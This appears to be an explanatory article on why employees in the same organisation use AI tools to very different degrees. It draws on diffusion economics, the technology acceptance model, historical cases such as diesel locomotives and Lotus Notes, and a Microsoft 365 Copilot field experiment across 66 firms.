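# Why AI use differs among teams, roles and individuals in the same organisation

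## What uneven adoption inside a firm means and what could explain it

Uneven adoption inside a firm means that people with the same employer, AI tool and rules for using it use the tool to very different degrees. For example, a company might buy a licence that covers everyone and publish one policy, but six months later one accountant opens the tool every morning and the accountant at the next desk has never logged in. Neither price nor company policy can explain this gap, because the company pays for the tool and the same policy applies to both accountants.

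Economists who study how technologies spread distinguish between interfirm diffusion, the spread of a technology from firm to firm, and intrafirm diffusion, its spread among the people and units of one organisation that has already acquired it. Interfirm diffusion can be much further along. In *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, Battisti and Stoneman studied computer-controlled machine tools in British metalworking and engineering. Many years after the tools first appeared, most firms might be using them while the tools still accounted for quite a small part of the industry's output. The share of companies "using AI" can hide a similar gap, because a company with three users counts as much as one with three thousand.

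The distinction also matters for statistics about individual workers. If a survey finds that marketers use AI more than bookkeepers do, the reason may be that marketing suits the tools better, or that marketers more often work for firms that bought them. To account for differences between firms, researchers use firm fixed effects, a statistical control that lets them compare a marketer only with other people in the same company.

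### What counts as use

Willingness to use a tool is a state of mind, and even a very willing person may never log in. Initial use means trying the tool at least once, and sustained use means continuing to use it. Intensity of use is how much a user uses the tool, measured for example in weeks active, messages sent or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

AI use in a workforce can look even on one of these measures and uneven on another. In an invented team of ten, everyone tries the new tool in January, so initial use is 100%. By June, six of them still use it. Two of the six send 400 messages a month each and the other four send 50 each, so two people produce 80% of the traffic. A manager who reports that everyone has tried the tool and a colleague who complains that two people account for most of its use are both right.

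*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on internal data from the workplace version of ChatGPT, found that use within firms that had bought it was spread broadly across job titles and levels of seniority but differed greatly in intensity. Looking only at which kinds of employee used the tool would therefore miss most of the variation.

Measured intensity of use also depends on the unit. With a chatbot, the number of messages is a fair measure of effort. An agentic tool, however, carries out multi-step work by itself, such as editing files or running commands, and one short instruction may start an hour of activity. Two engineers who send the same number of messages can therefore use very different numbers of tokens.

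Most of these figures come from usage logs, which software records automatically. Logs are good for measuring initial use, sustained use and intensity, but they don't record willingness or why a person stopped. Surveys can cover both, but they rely on what people remember and are prepared to admit.

### Three explanations and a rival

The simplest explanation is familiarity, which means a person's knowledge of what AI tools can do and experience in using them. An analyst who doesn't know that the tool can read a spreadsheet won't upload one, even if a colleague with the same job and temperament does so every day. Whole units can similarly differ in digital maturity, which is how far a firm or unit already has the data, systems, skills and habits that digital work requires. For example, a department that keeps its records on paper has little to enter into a chatbot.

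Another possibility is that people know what the tool can do but can't fit it into their work. A workflow constraint is a rule, approval, review step, system or time limit that makes a tool hard to use in the job as it stands. A lawyer whose client forbids sending documents to outside software faces one, and so does a nurse with four minutes between patients. Procedural inertia is the persistence of established ways of working after a better one has become available. For example, a team may keep filling in the monthly report by hand because it always has. Constraint and inertia look similar from outside, but the client's rule may have a very good reason behind it, while the team no longer has a good reason to do the report by hand.

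Attitudes toward automation could also explain uneven adoption. A person may distrust the output, fear losing their job, worry about what colleagues will think, or believe that the point of the work is to do it themselves.

In all of these explanations, low use is a gap that could in principle be closed. The rival explanation is task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI can technically help with. If a firm's copywriters use a chatbot all day and its electricians hardly touch it, the most likely reason is that the chatbot can write copy but can't wire a building. On this view, much of the unevenness is sensible, and a training course for the electricians would be a waste of time. Exposure rises as models improve, though, and it changes when a firm moves tasks between jobs.

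A similar disagreement predates AI. In *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, Battisti and Stoneman (2005) criticised the small literature on spread within firms for relying overwhelmingly on learning, the idea that use grows as information spreads and uncertainty falls. They proposed instead that a firm's use of a technology reflects how profitable it is for that firm. Their data on machine tools did not lead them to reject this explanation, but that does not show the learning account to be wrong. Almost the same disagreement applies to AI, where use may differ because some people are more familiar with the technology or because some benefit more from it.

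The categories overlap. A worker who calls the tool useless without having tried it has a negative attitude toward it and also lacks familiarity with it. If nobody has connected the chatbot to the client database, the sales team's difficulty in using it could be classed as low digital maturity or as a workflow constraint.

### Beliefs, workflows and organisations

The best-known account of why individuals adopt software explains it almost entirely by their beliefs. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, proposed that two beliefs are fundamental. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes that a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe that using it would be free of effort. In Davis's technology acceptance model, a system's features shape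 these two beliefs, which shape the person's intention to use the system, and that intention leads to use.

Davis wrote questionnaire scales for both beliefs and tested them in two studies, with 152 users and four programs in total. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with people's reports of their current use and at 0.85 with their predictions of future use, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The figures for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis also found signs in the regressions that ease of use may affect use partly by leading people to think a program is more useful.

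These numbers probably overstate the link between beliefs and usage, because the same people reported both. Later tests often didn't measure usage at all. Brereton, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?*, pointed out that researchers usually test the model against people's intention to use a system, which is again a measure of willingness. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* was an exception, and measured actual use of an email system instead of relying on self-reports. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, the original model explains about 40% of the variance in acceptance on average. A later extension explains 40% to 53% of the variance in intention but only around 36% of the variance in use. So the model leaves out much of what separates users from non-users,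 and some of that must affect whether people who want to use a tool actually use it.

The extensions added more causes. According to Marikyan and Papagiannidis, these include job relevance (how far a person thinks the system applies to their job), confidence in one's own ability with computers, anxiety about computers, and the belief that one has the organisational and technical resources to use the system. They can be read as versions of task exposure, familiarity, attitudes and workflow constraints, but each is a perception. An employee who rates the tool as irrelevant to the job may have a job with low exposure or may not know what the tool does, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

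*Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reviews 197 scholarly articles. It is a more recent attempt to order the causes, and it looks beyond the individual. It separates acceptance (psychological willingness) from adoption (the decision to put AI into the work) and usage (how often and how intensively people engage with it). An employee can be willing to use AI and sign up for it, but never use it.

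The causes of uneven adoption fall into three levels. At the individual level, studies most often identify trust in AI as a predictor of use, followed by fear of displacement. Openness and a proactive personality are associated with more use, and younger and less experienced workers take up the tools more readily. The workflow level covers how a firm divides tasks between people and machines, who is responsible for what, and the order of the steps. At the organisational level, the studies identify strategy, digital and data infrastructure, the integration of AI across departments, and support for employees, especially training.

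The scheme is useful for listing possible explanations but less useful for ranking them, because a predictor that many studies report may have only a small effect. Trust, for example, may be reported often because it is easy to ask about in a questionnaire. An organisational factor, such as a strategy or a data system, can explain differences between colleagues on its own only if it reaches them unequally, as when finance has clean data and human resources doesn't, or when half the staff missed the training. The scheme also has no separate level for task exposure, the rival explanation.

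### A worker's choice as a formula

Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, a study of a Gallup panel of American employees, offers a small model that makes it easier to see how these causes interact. Each worker picks a, the share of tasks to do with AI's help, somewhere between 0 and 1. The worker chooses a to make this as large as possible:

a·B(E, S) − c(a; θ)

B, the benefit per task, depends on E and S. E is how far the firm has embedded AI in the work through training, workflow redesign and connections to its computer systems. S is how clearly managers communicate about AI, such as which tools are acceptable and how to handle data. More embedding raises the benefit, and raises it further when the guidance is clear. The other term, c, is the burden on the worker of experimenting and adjusting. It is zero for someone who uses no AI and rises at an increasing rate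 as a grows. θ (theta) is psychological safety or trust, roughly how far people feel that an early mistake won't damage their career. A higher θ makes each extra bit of use less burdensome.

The worker adds AI-assisted tasks until the benefit of one more equals its cost. In an appendix, Makridis works this out for the cost a²/(2θ). The cost of one more unit of use is then a/θ, and setting it equal to the benefit, B, gives a = θB, up to a limit of 1, where AI helps with every task.

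Makridis assumes that the workers in a firm are identical and that E, S and θ come from the firm and its managers. To describe differences between colleagues, the model has to be extended so that B and θ vary from person to person. For example, using invented numbers, a worker with B = 0.8 and θ = 1 does 80% of their tasks with AI. A colleague with the same θ who sees a benefit of only 0.3 does 30%. Another colleague sees the full benefit of 0.8 but has a θ of 0.5, perhaps because the last person who made a mistake with the tool was reprimanded, and does 40%.

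In this version, everybody who sees any benefit uses AI at least a little, which doesn't fit the accountant who has never logged in. Including the one-off effort of getting started fixes this. At their best choice of a, the three workers have net gains of 0.32, 0.045 and 0.16. If signing up and learning the basics subtracts 0.05 from each gain, the worker who sees a benefit of 0.3 never starts, and the other two use AI as much as before. So a modest difference in benefit can determine whether someone uses AI at all.

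Each explanation affects one or more terms in the formula. Familiarity works mainly through *B*, because people act on the benefit they know about, and it also reduces the effort needed to learn. A unit's digital maturity is part of *E*. Workflow constraints reduce *B* when they slow each use, and they limit *a* when they forbid AI for certain tasks. Procedural inertia keeps *E* low because nobody has redesigned the work. Fear of blame or replacement acts like a low *θ*, while distrust of the output lowers the benefit a person expects. Low task exposure reduces the true *B* or limits *a*. If AI can help with only 40% of a job, *a* can't exceed 0.4.

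A log records only *a*. Three people with the same figure of 0.4 may have reached it for different reasons, and would respond differently to the same help. In the table, which continues the illustration, training adds 0.2 to the benefit a worker sees, and reassurance raises θ to 1.

| Worker | B | θ | Ceiling on a | Use now | After training | After reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees little benefit | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
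| Feels unsafe | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Has few suitable tasks | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A researcher can't tell these workers apart by their level of use alone. Comparing people in the same occupation holds task exposure roughly constant. Giving information to randomly chosen employees tests the effect of familiarity, and observing what happens when a manager's behaviour changes may reveal something about θ. Even then, the last row is ambiguous, because a worker whose employer forbids AI for 60% of the job has the same ceiling as one whose job is 60% beyond what AI can do. Neither training nor reassurance will raise either worker's use. A researcher could distinguish them only if the employer lifted the rule, which would raise the first worker's ceiling but not the second's.

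## Earlier technologies: diesel locomotives, a 1980s expert system and Lotus Notes

Decades before generative AI, researchers were asking why organisations that had bought a new technology used it so unevenly. The American economist Edwin Mansfield was one of the first to measure this, in a 1963 study of how railroads replaced steam locomotives with diesels. *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) repeats the study's design and results and adds evidence on other railroad technologies.

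### How fast railroads replaced steam

All the major American railroads had begun to use diesels within about fifteen years. To find out how quickly individual railroads switched once they had started, Mansfield measured how long diesels took to go from 10% to 90% of the locomotives at thirty randomly chosen large railroads. The average was nine years, but six railroads took only three or four and three took fourteen or more.

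To explain the differences, Mansfield began with the places that a railroad still had to fill. If a railroad needs 100 diesels to replace all its steam engines and owns 10, it has 90 places left. Mansfield assumed that the share of these places filled each year rises as the railroad gets closer to finishing, because managers who already run many diesels are less uncertain about whether they pay. If p is the proportion of places already filled and b is a constant for that railroad, it fills a share bp of the remaining places each year. The remaining places are 1 − p of the total, so p grows at the rate

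dp/dt = b·p·(1 − p)

(Mansfield also assumed that p approaches zero as one goes back in time, which removes a constant from the equation.) The solution is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here t is time in years, a sets when the process starts and b sets its speed. The curve is S-shaped. With b = 0.5, the diesel share grows by about 4.5 percentage points a year when it is at 10%, because the railroad has little experience with diesels. Growth peaks at 12.5 points a year when the share reaches 50%, then falls back to about 4.5 points at 90%, because few steam engines are left to replace.

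The time from 10% to 90% follows from the ratio p/(1 − p), which equals e^(a + bt). This ratio is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.39/b. A railroad with b = 0.5 therefore needs about 8.8 years, close to the average that Mansfield found. The table converts Mansfield's counts into values of b in the same way.

| Years from 10% to 90% diesel | Number of railroads | Implied b (per year) |
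|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 6 | 1.10–1.46 |
| 5–7 | 3 | 0.63–0.88 |
| 8–10 | 11 | 0.44–0.55 |
| 11–13 | 7 | 0.34–0.40 |
| 14 or more | 3 | 0.31 or less |

Some of this spread comes from counting engines owned instead of engines running. When Mansfield used data on how much freight work the diesels did, the differences between railroads shrank but were still considerable.

Railroads converted faster if diesels were more profitable for them, if they had started later, if they had more cash and other liquid assets, and if they were smaller. A model with these four factors explained about 70% of the variation in speed. The evidence is by far the strongest for a late start, whose estimated effect is six times its standard error. The ratio is nearly three for liquid assets, less than two for profitability and a little above one for size, so the apparent advantage of small railroads may be due to chance.

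Mansfield's explanation is that the late starters had learned from other railroads, which had by then run diesels for years, making the risk easier to judge. This is a version of the familiarity explanation, and the kind of learning account that Battisti and Stoneman later criticised. Another possible reason is that late starters could buy better machines, because diesels gained power and better cooling systems after the Second World War. Mansfield asked each railroad for one average payback period covering 1946 to 1957, which can't fully separate the effect of better knowledge from that of better engines.

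Other economists have used diesels to argue that information matters. In *Competitive Diffusion*, Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993) noted that railroads went on buying new steam engines long after diesels had come into use. They argued that already owning old technology therefore does not fully explain why firms keep it, and proposed that firms differ because it is costly to find out what other firms know. The S-shaped curve is weaker evidence for learning, since other processes produce it too. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, treats logistic growth as a sign of selection among rival innovations, in which the better one gradually displaces the worse.

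This is little evidence about personal attitudes, because Mansfield compared companies, and train drivers who disliked diesels could not choose to keep buying steam engines. Mansfield suggested that conservative managers and the attitude of railway labour might help explain why innovations seemed to spread more slowly among railroads than among steel, coal or brewing firms, but measured neither.

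Cost also limits the comparison with AI. Locomotives were large investments, so it makes sense that a railroad's liquid assets affected how fast it bought them. Liquid assets don't explain differences among colleagues whose employer has already paid for their AI licences. Mansfield's model also treats the return on a diesel as constant and sets the final number of diesels in advance, at the number needed to replace every steam engine. AI models improve within months, and nobody knows what share of office work they will end up doing. Railroads also knew where to use a locomotive, while firms that buy generative AI are still learning where it fits in their workflow, according to *How Organizations Use AI*.

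### Buying without deploying

The railroads in Mansfield's sample all reached 90%, but many firms that buy software get nowhere near that. The best-known example is computer-aided software engineering (CASE), a family of tools from the 1980s and 1990s meant to make programmers more productive. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cited a study which found that, a year after introduction, 70% of CASE tools were not in use, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used.

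Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, called this problem the assimilation gap. They measured it as the difference between the curve for the cumulative share of firms that have acquired a technology and the curve for the share that have deployed it.

Mansfield's formula shows how large the gap between buying and deploying a tool can become. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of firms have bought and deployed a tool, and that purchases then spread with b = 1 and deployment with b = 0.5. After 4.4 years, 90% of firms own the tool but only 50% have deployed it. An analyst who looked only at sales would think the technology had nearly finished spreading.

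Fichman and Kemerer applied their measure to three software technologies. The gap was very large for CASE and moderate but statistically significant for relational databases (which store data in linked tables) and fourth-generation languages (which let programmers write less detailed instructions). They cautioned against inferring from sales that a technology is bound to become widely used.

Fichman and Kemerer identified two characteristics that can make a gap more likely. One is increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. A firm might buy such a tool because it expects everyone else to, then wait to see whether they do before using it. The other is a knowledge barrier, which their earlier paper, *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations*, describes as the burden of organisational learning that comes with complex technologies.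 A firm could easily buy a CASE tool, but a whole department had to learn a new way of writing software to use it well.

Knowledge barriers fit the familiarity explanation. They also suggest why digital maturity could matter, since a unit that already has the relevant skills has less to learn. Kemerer explained the unused CASE tools slightly differently, arguing that firms may have misread the learning curve. For example, if programmers are slower on their first project with a new tool and the firm judges the tool by that project, it will give up just before the benefits arrive. The problem is then due to the manager's impatience as well as the programmers' inexperience.

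The assimilation gap, like the share of companies "using AI", compares firms, so it doesn't show how use is spread within each one. In a warning similar to Fichman and Kemerer's, *How Organizations Use AI* says that firms' rapid adoption of generative AI should not be equated with an immediate transformation of productivity.

A chatbot needs much less preparation than a CASE tool. It works in a browser on the day the firm buys it, so some use is likely to begin at once, and the gap may instead be between people who use it heavily and people who tried it only once or twice. Firms can also often cancel unused subscriptions, which they could not do with software they had bought outright. Employees may even use a chatbot through personal accounts before their employer has bought anything, in which case a count of purchases understates use.

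### Whose use depends on a manager

Studies of individual employees address more directly why two colleagues differ in their use of a technology. Leonard-Barton and Deschamps (1988), in *Managerial Influence in the Implementation of New Technology*, studied salespeople whose company offered them an expert system, an early form of AI that applies rules drawn from human specialists. The system helped them work out which combination of parts a customer's computer order required.

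Leonard-Barton and Deschamps tested whether managers influence every subordinate's use of a new tool equally. They looked at four characteristics of each salesperson: how innovative the person was toward this kind of technology, how important they thought the configuration task was, how skilled they were at it, and how well they performed in their sales job. Salespeople who were low on these characteristics perceived their managers as influencing their use of the system, while those who were high on them generally did not.

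The version of Makridis's model with a one-off cost of getting started (0.05 in the earlier example) helps explain this. If a manager's encouragement is worth 0.01 to each worker, it raises the gain of the worker who saw little benefit from 0.045 to 0.055, which exceeds the cost, so that worker now starts. The worker with a gain of 0.32 would have started anyway and has no reason to say that the manager made a difference.

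The result gives some support to the attitude explanation, because innovativeness toward a technology is an attitude. The importance of the task is harder to classify, because salespeople who thought configuration unimportant may have disliked it or may have sold simple machines that hardly needed it. In the second case, their low interest reflects low task exposure. The result for skill is a little surprising, because one might expect the people who were worst at configuring computers to be the most eager for the program's help. Perhaps they were less able to tell whether its answers were right, or avoided the task.

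The measure of influence has an important weakness because it relies on the salespeople's own perceptions. A confident, successful salesperson may be reluctant to admit that a manager's opinion mattered. The finding also doesn't show that more encouragement would have led the less innovative salespeople to use the system as much as their colleagues did.

Managers may find it harder to direct the use of AI today, because a general chatbot can help with dozens of tasks and they may not know which of them suit a particular employee. An expert system for configuring computers had one obvious purpose, so a manager could simply tell people to use it for their next order. Managers also have less control over access. A salesperson in the 1980s could hardly get hold of the company's expert system privately, but an employee with an unenthusiastic manager can now use a chatbot on a phone without mentioning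 it, so some apparent non-use in such a team may be hidden use. The expert system also contained rules that people had to update, whereas an employee who rejected a chatbot two years ago may be judging a far weaker product than today's.

### Software for sharing in a competitive firm

Leaders' encouragement may achieve little if the firm's own rules penalise people for using the tool. *Learning from Notes* (Orlikowski, 1992) describes such a case at a large consulting firm, given the pseudonym Alpha. The firm had given all its consultants and support staff Lotus Notes, a program that combined email with shared databases and discussion forums. Its leaders wanted consultants to use Notes to share their expertise.

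Orlikowski studied one large office for five months in 1991, beginning before Lotus Notes arrived. She drew on documents, meetings, training classes and 91 interviews of about an hour each. The interviews covered principals (the top rank), managers, senior consultants and administrators, and 32 of the interviews were with technology staff. People took up email quickly and liked it, but they hardly began to share expertise.

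Part of the trouble was that people didn't know what Notes was. A few weeks before they got it, one person asked whether it was a new version of 1-2-3, the Lotus spreadsheet. Another thought it was "big email". Alpha's technology chief had decided "to blast Notes through our organization as quickly as possible", without pilots, believing that people would discover new ways of working as they used it. The staff who installed the software were too busy to explain it. Training was either a videotape and workbook or up to four hours in a classroom, and it covered functions such as editing and searching a database, but not what a team of consultants might do with a shared one.

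Orlikowski argued that people understand a new technology through "technological frames", which are assumptions formed by older technologies. The consultants knew spreadsheets and word processors, which one person uses alone, so they treated Notes as another personal tool. One manager was pleased that a secretary could now send a memo by pushing a button instead of making twenty copies. The manager knew how to use Notes, but used it only to do an old task faster.

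Alpha's billing system gave people a separate reason to limit their use of Notes. The firm judged consultants largely by the hours they billed to clients, and most of them didn't see time spent on Notes as client work. One, who already read office mail on the train home because there was no client to bill for it, asked, "What would I charge it to?" Consultants could fit in a few minutes of email a day, but learning to do more would have taken billable time or evenings and weekends. The billing rule was therefore a workflow constraint that discouraged heavy use.

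The promotion rules discouraged sharing even among people who understood the software. Alpha had an "up or out" career path with relatively few promotions each year, so consultants competed to stand out. One consultant was trying to develop a special area of expertise and saw that a colleague who learned it would get the credit. Another said that people who put what they knew into a Notes database would "lose power". These consultants were right that sharing would benefit the firm at their own expense, and more training would not have changed that.

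People also worried about being blamed for memos that carried their names in a database. A memo might go out of date, or a stranger in another city might rely on it without knowing its caveats. The office had no rules about the quality of the data, its confidentiality or who could see it. Principals were concerned that managers would read clients' financial information and then leave for a competitor.

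Orlikowski's best evidence that the rules mattered comes from comparing groups within the firm. Principals, who no longer had to compete for promotion, took a longer view of Notes. Alpha's technology staff, who faced neither billable hours nor the up-or-out system, used it to share solutions to technical problems. But the technology staff also knew far more about software, and principals had been the main audience for the technology chief's talks. Because familiarity and incentives differed together, interviews in one office can't establish how much each contributed. The two also affected each other, since a consultant who can't think of a use for Notes on a client's project has no client to charge for the time.

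The study covers only the first few months, and Orlikowski warned that people's views might change with experience. Notes could support cooperation in the right setting. Orlikowski's later *Evolving with Notes* describes a customer support department that introduced it successfully and then, over two years, changed how its staff divided work, collaborated and used what they knew. Shared records may suit support work better than consulting, so the difference between the two cases may come from the tasks as well as the rules around them.

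The promotion problem applies only partly to AI. A consultant who added to a Notes database did the work while colleagues got most of the benefit, and the database was of little use until many people had contributed. A chatbot helps its user even if nobody else in the office uses it. In a firm like Alpha, competition for promotion might well push people to use AI more, and to do it quietly on a private account, which was impossible with Notes because it ran on the firm's network. But they would have little reason to tell their colleagues which uses had worked, so the differences in familiarity could persist.

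## Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 firms: how much use differs among people given the same tool

Researchers can measure employees' use of an AI tool more easily when the employer supplies it than when employees use chatbots on private accounts. The best measurement of an employer-supplied tool comes from a field experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024 and recorded the weeks in which each person with access to Copilot used it.

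Copilot appeared inside programs that people already had open. In Teams, it could transcribe a video meeting, summarise it and answer questions about the discussion. In Outlook it could summarise a long email exchange or draft a reply, and in Word it could draft text and answer questions about a document.

Microsoft was then selling each company at most 300 licences, enough for only a small fraction of its office staff. Firms that joined the experiment agreed to give out at least 50 licences by lottery and to recruit at least two workers for each of those licences. The winners were free to use Copilot or ignore it, and the others kept their existing software. Because of the lottery, access did not simply go to the workers who asked first or had the keenest managers. Microsoft's usage logs covered both groups for at least four months before the licences arrived and usually for 24 weeks afterwards.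 They recorded actions, such as opening an email or joining a meeting, but not what anyone wrote or said.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time. The company reviewed the paper for privacy, but the researchers had full discretion over the results. The results are not especially favourable to Copilot.

### Nearly everyone tried it

Over 90% of the lottery winners used Copilot at least once, but only 1.6% used it every week. On average they used it in 41% of the weeks, and people typically differed from that average by 30 percentage points (the standard deviation). Over 24 weeks, a person 30 points above the average used Copilot in 17 weeks and a person 30 points below it in fewer than three.

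Some of this spread would exist even if everyone were equally inclined to use the tool, because one person happens to have more suitable work in a given week than another. To see how much, suppose that every worker had the same 41% chance of using Copilot each week, independently of other weeks. The standard deviation over 24 weeks would then be

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 24) ≈ 0.10

or 10 points. The actual figure is three times as large, so most of the spread must come from differences between people that lasted for weeks or months.

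Use was highest at the start, when 55% of the winners used Copilot in a given week. Some of them were probably curious, and some firms were running introductory training. By the last two months the weekly share had settled at around 37%. Copilot was still used much more than the CASE tools, which went largely unused. With Copilot, the main gap was between occasional users and people who used it almost every week.

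A week in which someone asked for one summary counts as much as a week in which they asked for two hundred, so people probably differed more in how heavily they used Copilot than in how many weeks they used it. But the logs covered only Copilot. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year when the experiment began, and a worker who never used Copilot may have used ChatGPT every day. Some of the apparent differences in AI use may therefore reflect which AI people preferred.

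The level of use is also hard to generalise from. Dillon and colleagues point out that use may have been lower because workers in 2023 and 2024 knew less about generative AI and the tools were less developed, but that firms may have recruited people who were especially likely to be enthusiastic. All the participants relied heavily on Microsoft's office programs for their work. Where firms supplied job details, the participants were mostly early to mid-career analysts, project managers and providers of professional services. Use would probably vary more across a whole company, which also employs people who rarely open Word or Outlook.

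### Differences between firms and differences inside them

Average use varied widely among firms. The lottery winners used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks on average at the firm with the lowest use, and in 75% at the firm with the highest. That range is wider than one might expect, given that all of these firms were large and had volunteered to be early adopters.

Dillon and colleagues compared how well several kinds of information predicted a person's use, measured by R², the share of the variation in use that each kind accounts for. The R² for firms would be 0% if knowing someone's firm didn't improve a guess about their use at all, and 100% if everyone within a firm used Copilot equally often but use differed between firms.

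An invented example shows how the calculation works. Three people at firm A use Copilot in 10%, 30% and 50% of weeks, and three at firm B use it in 30%, 50% and 70%. The average of all six is 40%. Guessing 40% for each person gives errors of 30, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30 points, whose squares add up to 2,200. Guessing each firm's average instead (30% for A and 50% for B) reduces that total to 1,600. The reduction of 600 is 27% of 2,200, so the R² is 27%.

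The real figure for firms was close to this:

| Information about each worker | Share of variation in use explained |
|---|---|
| Industry | 4.5% |
| Industry and the month the firm started | 11.5% |
| Earlier work patterns | 11.8% |
| Earlier work patterns and coworkers' licences | 11.9% |
| Earlier work patterns, coworkers' licences and industry | 15.4% |
| Firm | 25.6% |
| Earlier work patterns, coworkers' licences and firm | 29.5% |

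"Earlier work patterns" are eight measures of what a person did before the experiment, such as the number of emails they read and the hours they spent in Teams meetings and in Word. "Coworkers' licences" means the share of a person's closest colleagues who also had Copilot.

Dillon and colleagues stress that the firm is by far the strongest predictor of use, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The other three quarters or so is among people in the same firm. Comparing people only with others at their own firm reduces the standard deviation from 30 points to about 26 (30 × √(1 − 0.256)), and also accounting for work patterns and coworkers' licences reduces it only to about 25. Two colleagues who got the same tool from the same employer in the same month therefore differed almost as much as two participants picked from anywhere in the experiment.

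How much of the variation firms explain also depends on which firms take part. An earlier draft by Dillon and colleagues, from April 2025, covered 56 firms. The firm with the lowest use averaged 21% of weeks, and differences between firms explained 18.4% of the variation. When the sample grew to 66 firms, the lowest average fell to 6.3% and the share explained rose to 25.6%, probably because some of the added firms had very low use. In both versions, most of the variation was within firms.

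### What the firm effect might contain

The lottery doesn't help explain why firms differed, because it only decided who received a licence within each firm. Dillon and colleagues suggest training and managerial practices as explanations, but they couldn't measure either. The firm effect would support the familiarity explanation if it came from training, but if it came from managers, it might instead reflect how safe people felt experimenting or how well the firm had fitted Copilot into their work.

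Differences between firms may also reflect who took part and when they started. Each firm chose its own participants, some from a single department and others from many parts of the company. A firm that entered its project managers might therefore have higher use than one that entered its accountants, even if their cultures were identical. The time of year or the state of the product when a firm started may matter as well. Industry alone explained 4.5% of the variation in use, while industry and starting month together explained 11.5%, still less than half of what the firm explains.

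Meeting software may also have affected how much people used Copilot. They used it most often in Teams, but Dillon and colleagues report that ten of the firms held their video meetings mainly in non-Microsoft programs. Workers there had little reason to use Copilot's most popular feature, even if they understood it well and liked AI. This workflow constraint would affect everyone in the firm.

Coworkers' licences made little difference. Comparing people in the same firm, Dillon and colleagues estimate that increasing the share of a person's close coworkers with Copilot from zero to the median of 11.9% would raise that person's use by 0.65 percentage points. By the same estimate, going from zero to every close coworker having a licence would raise it by only 5.5 points. However, a colleague who has a licence but never uses it can't teach others from experience, and among Microsoft's own engineers,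 a person's use is more strongly associated with coworkers' actual use.

### How much of the rest is task exposure

The eight measures of people's earlier work are a rough guide to task exposure, because someone who spends ten hours a week in meetings has more for a meeting assistant to do than someone who spends one. As expected, people with more exposure generally used Copilot more. Dillon and colleagues find that, among people in the same firm, the share of weeks in which someone used Copilot was about 0.9 percentage points higher for each extra hour a week in Teams meetings, and about 1.2 points higher for each extra hour in Word. People who often read or edited other people's documents also used it more.

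Email is the exception. Someone who had read 100 more emails a week than a colleague used Copilot in a smaller share of weeks, by about 2 percentage points, even though the tool saved the most time on email. Perhaps the people who read the most email had the least time to learn a new tool, but this can't be determined from the logs.

All of these associations are small. Together with coworkers' licences, the eight measures explain only 5% of the variation in use among people in the same firm. This is evidence against a simple version of the rival explanation, in which people use Copilot in proportion to the hours they spend in the programs it works with. A subtler version, in which use also depends on what people do in those hours, could still be true. Two people who each spend ten hours a week in meetings look the same in these data, but one may chair long planning discussions that need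 written minutes while the other has short conversations that nobody needs to record.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using finer categories of work in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They found that task exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do so. People who do very similar work therefore differ a great deal in their use of AI, although they may also have different employers, some of which may supply no AI at all.

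The unexplained variation in the Copilot experiment includes the effects of people's prior knowledge of AI, their trust in its output, their immediate manager, the details of their jobs and their use of rival tools. It therefore does not measure attitudes or any other single cause. It also includes chance differences from week to week. In the earlier calculation, these chance differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with an actual 30, so they accounted for about a ninth of the total variance.

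### What Copilot did to email

Before the experiment, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Winning a licence reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours across all winners, including those who hardly used Copilot. Dillon and colleagues estimated that regular users, defined as people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%.

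The researchers used the licence lottery to estimate how much time regular use saved, because people who take up a new tool may manage their email differently from everyone else anyway. The two estimates, 1.3 hours a week per lottery winner and 3.6 per regular user, imply that the lottery created about 36 additional regular users for every 100 licences. Together, 100 winners saved about 130 hours a week, and dividing that among 36 people gives 3.6 hours each.

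This division credits the whole saving to regular users. It is correct only if people who used Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks saved no time, which seems unlikely. If they saved some, the figure for regular users is too high. This helps to explain why the headline number has changed from version to version, while the saving per licence has hardly moved:

| Version | Who counts as a user | Weekly email time saved per user | Saved per person offered Copilot |
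|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Used it in at least 42% of weeks | Nearly 3 hours (25%) | 1.4 hours |
| May 2025 | Used it in more than half of weeks | 3.6 hours (31%) | 1.3 hours |
| Later revision | The 80% of winners who used it | 2 hours (17%) | 1.4 hours (12%) |

In the revision, Dillon and colleagues look only at the second half of the six months, when people had had time to get used to the tool. The percentages in the last row and the saving per person offered Copilot come from a summary for Microsoft customers, Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. A looser definition of a user spreads roughly the same total saving over more people, so the saving per user is smaller. Two hours a week is probably a better estimate of an ordinary user's saving than 3.6, and the last column is the relevant one for a firm deciding how many licences to buy.

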